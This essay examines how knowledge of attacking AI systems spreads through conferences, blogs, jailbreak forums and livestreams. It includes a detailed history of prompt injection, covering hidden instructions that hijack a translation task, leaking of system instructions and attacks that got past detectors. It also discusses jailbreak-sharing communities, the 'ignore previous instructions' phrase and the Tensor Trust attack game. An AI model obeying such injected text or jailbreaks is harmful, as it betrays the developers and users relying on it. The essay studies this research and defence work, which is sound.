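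Most talks leave only a few minutes for questions. In August 2026, AI Village gave visitors longer by adding posters, which are common at academic conferences, to its programme at DEF CON 34. It accepted 34 posters and scheduled two or three for each hour of Friday and Saturday. Presenters stood beside their posters, and visitors could question them for up to an hour. The village also held six hour-long fireside chats, which it invited people to interrupt.

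A visitor who has failed to repeat an attack can ask the author about details the poster leaves out. This works well when the author didn't realise that others needed them. It helps less with secrets, because an author who works for a security company may have the same reasons to hold back as the laser scientists did.

Posters also leave a record. AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) held six posters in late July, before the event. By September, about a month later, the village's site listed 30 of the 34. The village publishes posters as submitted, and their abstracts vary in how much an outside reader could check. Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin tested whether hidden instructions could spread from one AI agent to another through a shared workplace tool. They counted a success only if the second agent took an action it should not have, and they reported 21 successes in 26 tests. In his abstract,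 David Kuznicki reported only that his automated tool for solving security puzzles had "a high success rate".

Two years after he had to ask an organiser what a flaw was, Shea-Blymyer returned to present two posters, one of them about writing better red-teaming reports.

### In the corridor

People who attend conferences often say that the conversations matter more than the talks. Semgrep quotes an unnamed veteran who goes to Las Vegas every year because a single conversation will save him ten times what the trip costs. But Gadi Evron, who organised [un]prompted, opened the March meeting with a talk subtitled "Research conferences aren't effective", which Joe Stewart had first given years earlier at ACoD, another security gathering. According to the abstract in Thinkst's *Opening Words* (2026), part of the security company's catalogue of conference talks, the problem is that people leave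 their meetings to chance. They may run into between three and twelve people, without knowing who in the crowd could help them or whom they could help, and shy people find this even harder. Evron promised a plan to fix this, but the abstract doesn't describe it.

More than 700 people attended [un]prompted in person, so attendees were unlikely to meet any particular person there. Someone who met twelve people would have missed over 98% of the other attendees. The builders of the TEA laser had the same problem and mostly got help through people they already knew. A conference can give people new contacts, but it mainly strengthens existing relationships if everybody talks to friends.

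Conference attendees learn a lot from presentations, and a sizeable part of this learning is unplanned, according to researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023). They studied 2,404 people who attended 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020. The attendees had marked the talks they liked in scheduling software, and the researchers checked whether they later cited the papers. The finding does not contradict Evron, whose complaint was about meetings between people. Citations would also miss most of what a practitioner learns, since someone who changes how they test a product seldom publishes a paper saying where the idea came from.

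Meeting in person also helps people decide whom to believe. The Glasgow physicists accepted the Moscow sapphire figures after watching the Russians work for a few days, well before they could match those figures themselves. A conference offers less of this contact, but people can still see how a speaker handles an awkward question, or hear over lunch how many attempts a demonstration took. They may also meet the same people again. At BSidesLV in 2026, 37 speakers (about 17%) had also spoken the year before, and at Black Hat 29 (about 12%) had.

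Trust gained in person can keep a tester trying an attack that rarely works, as it kept the Glasgow physicists going. But having lunch with a speaker or seeing them present confidently is not evidence that anyone else has obtained the result.

Very little of this reaches people who were not there. In the week of the March conference, the tl;dr sec newsletter issue *Unprompted Talk Summaries, AI Bot Hacking GitHub Actions* included an overheard remark about taking control of a satellite, but did not explain how it was done.

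### What gets recorded

Semgrep says that 54% of the 2025 programme in Las Vegas went unrecorded, but its figures are inconsistent. The three events held 1,123 sessions, and 603 videos came out over the following year. That would mean 54% of the sessions were recorded, which suggests that somebody swapped the recorded and unrecorded shares. Yet Semgrep also says that two-thirds of DEF CON's 874 sessions never became available. The remaining third is about 291 sessions, and adding the 222 recordings from the other two events makes 513, or 46% of the total, which would leave 54% unrecorded.

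Both calculations happen to give 54%, but they can't both be right. If each of the 603 videos shows a different session, as many as 381 came from DEF CON, which is 44% of its programme and well above a third. Some sessions may have more than one video, though. Whichever figure is wrong, about half of what people presented that week has no public recording.

The gap in recordings was almost entirely at DEF CON. Excluding the Skytalks series, BSidesLV filmed 121 of the 124 talks it was allowed to film, and Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 main talks.

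Recordings of the talks took months to reach the public. BSidesLV released all its videos at once in December, four months after the event. Black Hat gave ticket holders early access but took seven months to open its recordings to everyone. DEF CON's villages released theirs at different times, and even the fastest had a median delay of 61 days. Such delays matter little for a talk on how to organise a testing team, but an attack on a particular chatbot may no longer work by the time the video appears.

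Newer conferences have done better. [un]prompted (2026) released every session of its March meeting as a podcast, in 58 episodes, and at least some of the talks were on YouTube by April. Before the recordings came out, people relied on notes. The writer of tl;dr sec, who had helped the programme committee, posted short summaries of two talks with his own photographs of the slides. Readers could learn from the summaries which projects to look up, but most of the detail was missing.

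Stanford University held a conference in June that originated in academia. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026) describes it as a new annual meeting where academic researchers and practitioners discuss the year's most important results. A programme committee chose the talks, and anyone can nominate speakers for the next conference. Of the 29 full talks in the programme, 28 have a video and 18 have a paper (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Readers can look up the methods behind those 18 talks, which Black Hat's audience often can't do for the talks there.

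The written record is thin for the other eleven talks. In seven of them, the speakers listed only a company as their employer, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One session, "Reports from the trenches", included two OpenAI employees speaking about attacks against AI agents in real use, and has a video but no paper. Unlike university researchers, company staff usually don't need publications for their careers, and their employers may prefer that they write nothing down. At the conference, these speakers explained in public what they might otherwise have told only their colleagues.

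### From a talk to a written account

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave one of the most widely discussed talks at the March meeting of [un]prompted. He reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had found serious flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Attackers could exploit some of them over a network, and one dated from 2003. Carlini said he had never found such a flaw himself.

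Four weeks before the talk, on 5 February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had reported that AI models could now find severe flaws in large numbers. Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Other people spread the findings further before Anthropic published its next big report. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, links to a podcast of 25 March and a blog post of 30 March that discussed them.

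By early April, Lynch (2026), a software developer who had followed the talk, had written it up in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. It explains the oldest flaw in detail and describes how little guidance the agent needed. Lynch also searched the kernel's public records and found five flaws that Carlini had either fixed or reported, which connected a claim made in the talk to repairs that anyone can inspect.

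Lynch included a short script that he called similar to Carlini's. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), a news story based largely on Lynch's account, printed the same script as Carlini's own. Lynch also wrote that the flaw entered the kernel in March 2003, but the record he reproduced is dated 22 September. If the record is right, the flaw was about twenty-two and a half years old. These are small errors, but nobody had to check either text before publication, and a reader trying to repeat the work from the news story would not know that the script was a reconstruction.

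More importantly, neither Lynch nor InfoQ says how many times Carlini ran the agent or what share of its findings were real. Carlini said he had several hundred crashes he had not had time to check, and he refused to send the kernel's maintainers reports that might be worthless. Both accounts say that two older models found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found, but neither gives a number. Lynch later wrote in an online discussion that fewer than 20% of the findings in his own similar work were false alarms, but that is one user's estimate and may not apply to the kernel.

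Carlini's team published its next report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), on 7 April, five weeks after the talk. The team used the same simple set-up with a newer, stronger model and gave some of the numbers missing from accounts of the talk. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one. Anthropic hired experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. The team also said that all 112 bugs it had found with Opus 4.6 and reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

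In other ways, readers learned less from the report than they might from a talk. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so the team withheld the details. For some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from the document containing the details. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document comes out, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text since. The team promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. This is a sensible way to combine coordinated disclosure with some accountability. Until the documents appear, though, readers have to trust a company's description of its own product, and at first only selected partners could use the model.

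The talk led to more material. Carlini discussed it on the Risky Business podcast on 24 April (*Feature Interview*, 2026). On 8 June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini co-wrote, turned to flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. Later that month he gave a keynote at the Stanford conference, the only full talk for which the programme lists neither a video nor a paper.

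Written reports came out both before and after the talk, but they were company reports, not peer-reviewed papers, and the main later one was about a different model. The method spread easily because it needed so little human skill that a listener could describe it in a paragraph, and anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could try something like it. By contrast, nobody could build the TEA laser from a description. Telling real flaws from false alarms remained hard, and a twenty-minute talk is a poor way to teach that skill.

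### Who can take part

In 2026, tickets cost $110 for BSidesLV, $520 to $600 for DEF CON, and $2,495 to $3,399 for Black Hat. [un]prompted charged practitioners $175 for its March meeting and offered free tickets to people who needed them. For many people, travel costs more than the ticket. All five conferences described here took place in Las Vegas or the San Francisco Bay Area, so anyone from another continent needed flights, a hotel and often a visa. Speakers at [un]prompted's October meeting would get in free but had to pay for their own travel and accommodation.

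A large company can easily pay for an employee to attend a conference. Hobbyists, who worked out many of the early attacks on language models, have to pay their own way. Students and people in poorer countries find it even harder to afford. Nobody has measured how much knowledge conferences lose when these people can't attend, but their absence probably affects what testers learn to look for. A colleague from the right country could have quickly settled some of the dataset builders' questions about language and law.

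Recordings help with part of the problem. Roughly 1,500 people followed the March meeting online, about twice as many as attended in person. They could hear the talks on the day, but they could not be among the three to twelve people an attendee happened to meet.

Recording talks also keeps some people from giving them. The organisers of [un]prompted publish every talk, and they told applicants to settle any objections from their employer or its lawyers before applying. A tester whose employer forbids publication can't give the talk, but can still attend and describe the finding in private conversation.

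## Forums, chat groups and personal blogs

People who can't get to conferences in Las Vegas or San Francisco have many of the same conversations online. They post attacks on public forums such as Reddit, where anyone can read old threads, and in Discord chat groups, which people join through an invitation link. A chat message may scroll out of sight within an hour, so some people also write blogs, where they can correct an entry, add other people's replies and link back to it for years. A finding can pass through several of these places before it appears in a paper, and different people can get credit for it along the way.

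### How prompt injection got its name

Prompt injection is unusually well documented, beginning with a private message to OpenAI from Preamble, an AI safety company. On 3 May 2022, Preamble reported that outsiders could override a developer's instructions to the language model GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May.

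On 5 September, researchers at Preamble posted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). The paper reported a major security flaw in the public release of GPT-3 and looked for it in other models. Its title and abstract used the vocabulary of academic research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong), so a programmer who had just built a product on GPT-3 would have had little reason to open it.

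About a week later, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to do something else, and GPT-3 followed it. The attack still worked when he warned the model that the passage might try to trick it.

On 12 September, Simon Willison quoted Goodside's examples on his blog in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and explained why they mattered to people who wrote software. A developer usually joins fixed instructions to whatever the user types and sends the model a single block of text, so the model can follow the user's words as if they were the developer's. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database runs it. He thought prompt injection was the "obvious name" for the new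 problem. He also showed that the same method could make the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

Others joined in almost at once. Goodside suggested a safer way to lay out the instructions, and Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that got past it. Some proposed using a second model as a detector, so Marco Buono wrote an attack that got past the detector too. Willison added these to his blog entry and credited each contributor by name. A reader of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, told him about the paper by Branch and colleagues, and he linked to that too. Some programmers therefore found the paper through his blog, a week after it came out.

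On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users quickly got it to disclose its instructions and to threaten the US president. The next day Hackaday (2022), a technology site, explained the problem, and Willison noted that Ars Technica had quoted him in an article about the bot. He also turned one of his Twitter threads into a second blog entry, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), in which he admitted that he knew how to stop SQL injection but had no reliable way to stop prompt injection. By 17 September he had discussed the problem on a podcast. Preamble published its account of the private report on 22 September, saying it wanted to establish an accurate historical record.

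*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the paper that academics now usually cite, came out on 17 November. Perez and Ribeiro wrote that studies of how malicious users could exploit these models were scarce. They attacked 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website with text assembled from interchangeable parts, which they varied to see which ones mattered. Their best attack made the model print a hostile message instead of doing its task 58.6% of the time, or 70% when the message was harmless. Getting the model to reveal its instructions was harder and worked at most 23.6% of the time. The first kind of attack, with a hostile message, worked 13.8% of the time on the smallest version of GPT-3, compared with 58.6% on the newest. Perez and Ribeiro released their code so that other people could run the tests.

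| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the private report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Private report to OpenAI | 0 |
| 5 September | First paper | 125 |
| 12 September | Examples on Twitter and a name on a blog | 132 |
| 15 September | Twitter users take over a working bot | 135 |
| 16 September | Press coverage | 136 |
| 22 September | Private report becomes public | 142 |
| 17 November | Paper with success rates | 198 |

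The lag between practice and literature depends on the starting point. A paper measuring how often such attacks work came out 66 days after Goodside's examples, which is fast by academic standards. But the first paper came out a week before his examples and four months after the private report. Developers needed someone to tell them that the problem affected their own products, and Willison did that in one day.

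### Who got the credit

Preamble made the earliest report of prompt injection in this record, Goodside drew attention to it, Willison gave it its name, and Perez and Ribeiro measured it. Journalists mostly credited the people they could see on Twitter. Hackaday named both Goodside and Willison, while The Decoder, an AI news site, described Goodside as the first to notice the problem.

Academics credited the paper. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes the distinction between hijacking a model's task and leaking its instructions to Perez and Ribeiro, although Willison had demonstrated leaking two months before them. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) still introduced prompt injection by citing Perez and Ribeiro and a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, not the posts. This is normal academic practice,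 and Perez and Ribeiro's paper deserved the citations. It also won a best paper award at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. But someone who traces the idea back through footnotes will probably stop at November 2022 and miss the days in September when people proposed the obvious defences and others broke them.

Bloggers' rewards are mostly readers and calls from journalists. Willison's blog has 163 posts tagged "prompt-injection". Many bloggers quote what somebody else has written and add comments. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote a long Twitter post about prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's new web browser. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison quoted from the post, bolded the parts he thought important and added his own views. Readers get the company's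 claims and an informed outsider's doubts on one page, and they will still have the quotations if the original post disappears.

Annotation can also muddle the order of events. Willison's entry of 12 September 2022 describes the Twitter bot, which did not exist until 15 September, and some of his additions are undated. He wrote on 12 September that Goodside's post had appeared "yesterday", but the AI Incident Database's copy of *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) dates the post 12 September, probably because of time zones. Willison did date his most important correction. He had originally hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, where a program sends the command and the user's data separately, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the way language models currently work.

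Much of this record-keeping depends on one person's spare time, and nobody is obliged to repeat it the next year. The writer of tl;dr sec spent tens of hours indexing more than sixty AI talks from the 2024 Las Vegas conferences, with links to slides, papers and recordings where he could find them. Some speakers sent him links.

### What people post

Most people who share jailbreaks online don't write up their findings as carefully as Willison did. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the jailbreaks they share. It covers 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-collecting websites and two existing datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were labelled as jailbreaks by the people who posted them or the sites that carried them. The models these jailbreaks targeted are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful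 as history, but it is still one of the few to follow the same material across several platforms.

A few people posted many of the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 posted over more than a hundred days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers, and its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted the prompts to newer models. Inie and colleagues' participants also described a small circle of active people. Reddit's forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or roughly 1.4%. They extracted prompts that followed a standard format, so they will have missed some that people posted as screenshots or in passing, but most members probably came to read.

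New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. When Shen and colleagues read the messages around it, they found members asking each other not to post the prompts publicly, because they didn't want anyone to detect them. The researchers had found this server through a public directory. Groups that don't advertise themselves are presumably more careful, and nobody knows how much they hold back.

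Researchers can misread such studies too. Shen and colleagues reported 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) repeats the figure as communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Shen and colleagues counted how many characters had to change to turn one prompt into another, linked the prompts that were similar enough, and used software to sort the linked prompts into clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller clusters averaged two accounts and 42 days in circulation. The eleven larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people kept sharing and altering the prompts that worked and dropped the others.

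What people share also depends on the platform. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied people who make sexual images of others without consent, and found that makers and teachers dominated on 4chan while promoters of commercial tools did most of the sharing on Reddit. *TeleHunt* (2026) followed links between groups on the messaging service Telegram and identified 3,471 groups involved in cybercrime, most of them public or easy to enter. The researchers put only two in a category for tutorials, which suggests that few exist mainly to teach, though people may pick up techniques in the others. The search seldom led back to groups already found, so there are probably many more.

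Some academics set up groups of their own. Greshake, whose 2023 paper introduced prompt injection through web pages and other documents that a model reads, founded a Discord server for discussing and trying out attacks, according to the security company Pillar Security.

The technique of telling a language model to ignore its previous instructions has spread well beyond people who care about security. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes ordinary social media users who try it on accounts they suspect are bots. The best-known example is a screenshot, widely shared in 2023, in which an account with a Russian flag spreads false claims about the war in Ukraine until somebody's message exposes it as a language model. Nobody has verified the screenshot, but it taught many people that the technique existed.

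### Are these communities still getting better?

If people keep learning from each other, their attacks should become more sophisticated over time. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations with language models. Nearly two million came from two collections of chats with the general public. Others came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and from AI Village events at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024.

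Creo and colleagues used software to score how toxic (abusive or offensive) each side of a conversation was. They counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user and the model scored above a threshold, and as failed if only the user did, which gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. For a sample of about 104,000 conversations, they then calculated a dozen measures of how complex the users' messages were, including length, variety of vocabulary, how far the text could be compressed and how easily a small language model could predict the next word.

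Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. They differed most in length, but a message picked at random from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation only about 60% of the time. The complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, after OpenAI updated its models. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level and that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders has a limit.

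This is good evidence that ordinary users didn't start writing more elaborate messages, but much weaker evidence about skilled communities. Under this definition, someone who politely talks a model into giving dangerous instructions may not count as a jailbreaker, while someone who swears at a model that swears back counts as a successful one. Complexity is also a poor measure of skill, since an expert may need fewer words than a beginner. None of the six datasets came from a jailbreak forum or a private chat group, and most of the DEF CON and ShareGPT conversations that the researchers checked by hand weren't jailbreak attempts. The trend over time comes from a single collection of chats with the public. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks and found that they were about one and a half times as long as other prompts and grew longer over the year.

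Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide newer evidence from criminals in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms related to AI. They found 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 closely, then later extended the search to July 2026 and read another 575. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Many went back to sharing old jailbreaks for models they could download and run themselves, which never change but are slower and less capable. In 2026, the methods members described for the main commercial models became more elaborate.

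Attack complexity probably had no ceiling, at least among people who kept trying. Hughes and colleagues' account makes sense, although they read discussions instead of measuring attacks, and the members with the best methods had good reason to keep quiet about them. As companies improved their defences, simple methods stopped working, casual users gave up or moved to weaker models, and those who remained needed more complex methods. The average complexity of the general public's attacks could stay flat while this happened.

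In 2023, keeping a shared jailbreak working already took some skill in rewording it. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT that November, Shen and colleagues retested 55 of the prompts they had collected, and 39 worked less than 10% of the time. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

Hughes and colleagues also found that newcomers to the cybercrime forums valued company and a sense of belonging as much as information, which is one reason they doubt that chatbots will replace forums as a way to learn hacking. One member described jailbreaking as social engineering (manipulating people into giving things away) applied to a machine. Members who already knew how to lead a person gradually towards a forbidden subject could try the same approach on a model.

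### What disappears

In December 2025 Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that members had no warning and that visitors found only a notice saying the forum had broken one of Reddit's rules. Pillar Security had recommended the forum in a list of communities to follow, so readers who clicked the list's link after the ban would have found the same notice.

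Of the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, 225 (16%) came from the forum. Their dataset preserves those prompts but is less useful for recovering the discussions underneath. The researchers noticed that members often argued there about whether a prompt worked, which was the closest the forum came to peer review. The dataset also stops in 2023, two years before the ban.

JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on how well each jailbreak worked, stopped updating after May 2023. ShareGPT has shut down, though researchers still use a copy of more than 90,000 of its conversations. These examples don't show what share of all jailbreak posts has vanished. Measuring that would require a list of everything people had posted, and no such list exists for private groups.

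Forums can also lose members while they are still online. Members of the cybercrime forums said traffic was falling, and some blamed Google's AI summaries, which answer questions without sending anyone to the site. Others complained about members who posted chatbot-written explanations to build a reputation. One wrote that he came to the forum for human interaction and could talk to a chatbot elsewhere. When experienced members leave, newcomers can still read their old posts but can't ask them questions.

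Archives solve part of the problem. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps the collection that Hughes and colleagues used and licenses it to academic researchers. To protect the people in it, Hughes and colleagues don't name the forums and have reworded every quotation. That is reasonable, but it means a reader without a licence can't look up a discussion to check the paper's interpretation of it.

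### Whether to share openly

Bugtraq subscribers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether to publish attacks openly. People who do so say that they warn users and press companies to fix flaws. Critics answer that they also show attackers what to do. Both were true of prompt injection. Preamble kept its finding private for four months, while developers went on building products on GPT-3 without knowing about the flaw. After Goodside and Willison wrote about it publicly, developers knew within days, and pranksters were taking over a company's bot by the end of the week.

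Publication seems to have been the better choice in that case. Coordinated disclosure gives a company time to prepare a fix, but OpenAI had none to prepare, and Willison still doubted in 2023 that a general one was possible. Many of the people who could reduce the damage were outside developers whose software relied on OpenAI's model. The argument for publishing is weaker for a jailbreak that a single company could block in an afternoon, because a few days of silence would do little harm.

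Creo and colleagues worry more about academics than about forums. They argue that defences are holding because ordinary users don't invent sophisticated attacks, and that a researcher who publishes one could make it available to everyone. But the Discord members who asked each other to keep their prompts off public sites evidently thought publicity would help defenders more than other attackers. Jailbreaks on the cybercrime forums were short-lived, which suggests these members were at least partly right.

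Chen and colleagues measured both effects in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to protect a virtual bank account, and tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account. The researchers analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. For each attack a player received, they selected similar attacks circulating at the same time that had never reached that player.

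Players copied attacks that had beaten them, using 10.0% of them against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of matched attacks they hadn't received. Of the successful attacks in which the model granted access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. Owners returned within a week after only about a quarter of break-ins, but when they did, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks then fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against other players over the same period.

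Open records didn't turn many peaceful players into attackers. Of the 3,244 people who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. Players who were already active attackers did most of the copying. But these players had chosen to join a game in which attacking was allowed and earned points. Someone who finds a working jailbreak on a forum may have different reasons for using it or leaving it alone.

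Chen and colleagues suggest that companies could describe an attack to its target without printing the full text, or release the text only after the target has changed the defence. They haven't tested either idea, and their own results give some reason for caution. When an attack narrowly failed, players rarely copied it word for word, but they used related attacks about as often as after a successful one, so they seem to have learned the general approach from the failed attack. Withholding the exact words would mostly hinder people who can only copy, and would also make it harder for defenders to test whether a repair worked.

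## Livestreams and recorded demonstrations

Someone who livestreams their screen while working on a jailbreak shows each failed attempt, the order of the attempts and why they gave up on each one. A forum post usually contains only the wording that worked, though the writer may have tried thirty others first. Livestream viewers can also type questions into a chat. If the streamer keeps a recording, other people can watch the same work later, but they can't ask about it.

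Researchers have studied streams by programmers much more than streams by security testers. The comparison is useful because both groups spend long periods trying something, reading the result and guessing at the cause.

### What viewers can see

Alaboudi and LaToza (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming*, watched ten archived sessions by seven programmers, about 20 hours in all. One programmer tested several wrong explanations for a fault before a viewer suggested the right one. Another went through 69 problem reports and proposed changes that people had sent to his project, and some viewers asked when the session would end. He gave up on some problems partway through and moved on to others, which a written account would probably have left out.

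Drosos and Guo (2021), in *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming*, compare livestreaming to an apprenticeship in which the learner watches an expert do real work and hears the reasoning behind it. They analysed 20 videos, five each from web development, data science, digital art and gaming. In one, a data scientist working on results from the women's football World Cup noticed a score of 13–0 and searched the news to make sure it was real. The search had little to do with his analysis, but it showed viewers a habit he might not have thought to mention in a tutorial. He also wrote a program to collect some data from the web, then discovered that he already had it.

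Someone watching a tester attack a chatbot might notice how soon the tester starts a new conversation, or how many times they repeat a request before changing it. Visitors to a working TEA laser learned about the frame that held up the capacitor in much the same way. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and a stream is an easy way to pass it on.

Streams are a less reliable guide to pace. Two of the seven programmers said during their sessions that they usually did the same work faster offline. Alaboudi and LaToza suggest that a lack of suitable tools may be part of the reason.

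### What stays unspoken

Alaboudi and LaToza observed that streamers often went quiet while working out what had caused a fault. This is when a learner would most like to hear from them. One streamer told the researchers that people aren't used to thinking aloud while programming.

Talking more would only partly help. The data scientist in Drosos and Guo's study made a few charts to get a feel for his data without explaining why he had picked those charts. Drosos and Guo think experts recognise patterns more easily than they can turn them into rules. Other advice was hard to generalise because it depended so heavily on the situation. Some actions had become so routine that the expert no longer thought about them. One gamer told viewers to use a move "properly" without saying what that meant, and an artist's main advice on drawing eyes was to draw a hundred of them.

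A tester's sense that a model is about to comply is hard to teach through a livestream or recording. Viewers can see the reply that prompted it, but to develop the same sense they need to make their own guesses and check them. They could do this by pausing a recording before each reply and predicting it. They still wouldn't learn how the model would have answered a message of their own, and nobody would explain why that message was a poor choice if it was one.

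Live chat provides some of this help, mostly to people who speak up. In one session that Alaboudi and LaToza watched, only 12 of the more than 50 viewers wrote anything. Chen, Lasecki and Dong (2020) interviewed 14 streamers and 12 viewers for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming*, and some of the viewers said they fell behind but didn't want to interrupt. A recording solves that problem because people can pause and go back. Nine of the 12 viewers used recordings to find things that edited videos leave out, such as the streamer's reasoning or answers to questions, though it was hard to locate the right moment in several hours of video.

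### AI security sessions

In Prompt||GTFO, the online series that some of [un]prompted's founders ran, security practitioners show each other how they attack, defend and use AI systems. Goldberg's *Prompt||GTFO Season 1 AI Security Conversations* names twelve presenters from the first season's five sessions. Several demonstrated attacks, but others showed tools for ordinary work. Dean Valentine built a system that logs requests to a model so that developers can trace faults. Justin Borland used a model to write a program that extracts information from text 500 times faster than the model did.

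Goldberg's article gives most demonstrations a short paragraph. It doesn't cover how long the sessions lasted, how viewers took part or how many attempts a presenter needed before the demonstration worked. Readers can use the article to find people whose work interests them, but they can't learn much from it about those people's methods.

The [un]prompted conference emphasized demonstrations at its first meeting. It gave most speakers 20 minutes, plus 10 for questions, and told them to use as few slides as possible. That is long enough to show a tool working, but a tester may need an entire afternoon to search for a new attack.

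*Built and Secure with AI* is a monthly show-and-tell livestream advertised on the events site Meetup. Thirty-one Meetup groups jointly hosted one session, which 229 people attended. Harshad Kadam presented a system of decoys for protecting AI systems, and Nayan Goel presented a tool he had built to test for prompt injection. Viewers could question both presenters live, and anyone could apply to present at a later session.

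In some demonstrations, the audience takes part. AI Tinkerers, a network of local groups for people who build with AI, lists one called Jailbreak RUN, in which everyone on a Discord server tries to get a password out of a chatbot or make it perform a particular action. Participants can work together and learn from their own and each other's failures. Only active members of AI Tinkerers can watch its recent talks and demonstrations afterwards.

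Security training companies also use livestreams to reach large audiences. In TryHackMe's free YouTube session *Prompt Injection in 30 Minutes*, two presenters carried out an attack from start to finish. The events site Luma lists 6,587 people as having attended. The same page advertised a four-hour course for 45 people with two practical exercises.

### Showmanship and sponsors

A presenter with a half-hour slot needs an attack that works in that time. The obvious solution is to rehearse the attack or choose a weak target, but then viewers see it performed live without learning how the presenter found it. TryHackMe promised "No slides. No theory. Just hands-on", but only the presenters did the hands-on work.

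Presenters can also stage mistakes, as programming teachers sometimes do when they put a fault into their code to show students how to find it. This can teach a method, but it can't show how an expert decides where to look when the cause is unknown.

Some viewers prefer less polished demonstrations. One person interviewed by Chen and colleagues complained about streamers who pasted in code they had written beforehand, and another found videos without mistakes unrealistic. A web developer in Drosos and Guo's sample apologised for making a mess of a session, but the most popular comment under the video called his troubles "the best part". In July 2026 PentesterLab (2026), which teaches website security testing, called for more talks about process and failure and more room for unfinished work, arguing that this would relieve presenters of the pressure to pretend they had all the answers.

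Security companies have commercial ties to some of these events. Goldberg wrote that Prompt||GTFO had "No vendors in sight", but the article appeared on the website of Knostic, an AI security company. Knostic's founder and chief executive, Gadi Evron, also chairs [un]prompted, according to his biography for the ISSA LA Security Summit. The security companies Snyk and Sysdig sponsored the show-and-tell session. These ties don't mean that the demonstrations were misleading, and sponsors may pay for events that volunteers couldn't afford to run. But Goldberg describes the first season as "a live-fire exercise", and a company that sells protection benefits when viewers come away alarmed.

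Individual streamers also have reasons to impress. Two of the programmers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study said streaming had led recruiters or employers to contact them. The risk of harassment gives other people a reason to stay off camera. Of the six streamers in Chen and colleagues' study who were not men, four named harassment about their gender as their biggest worry.

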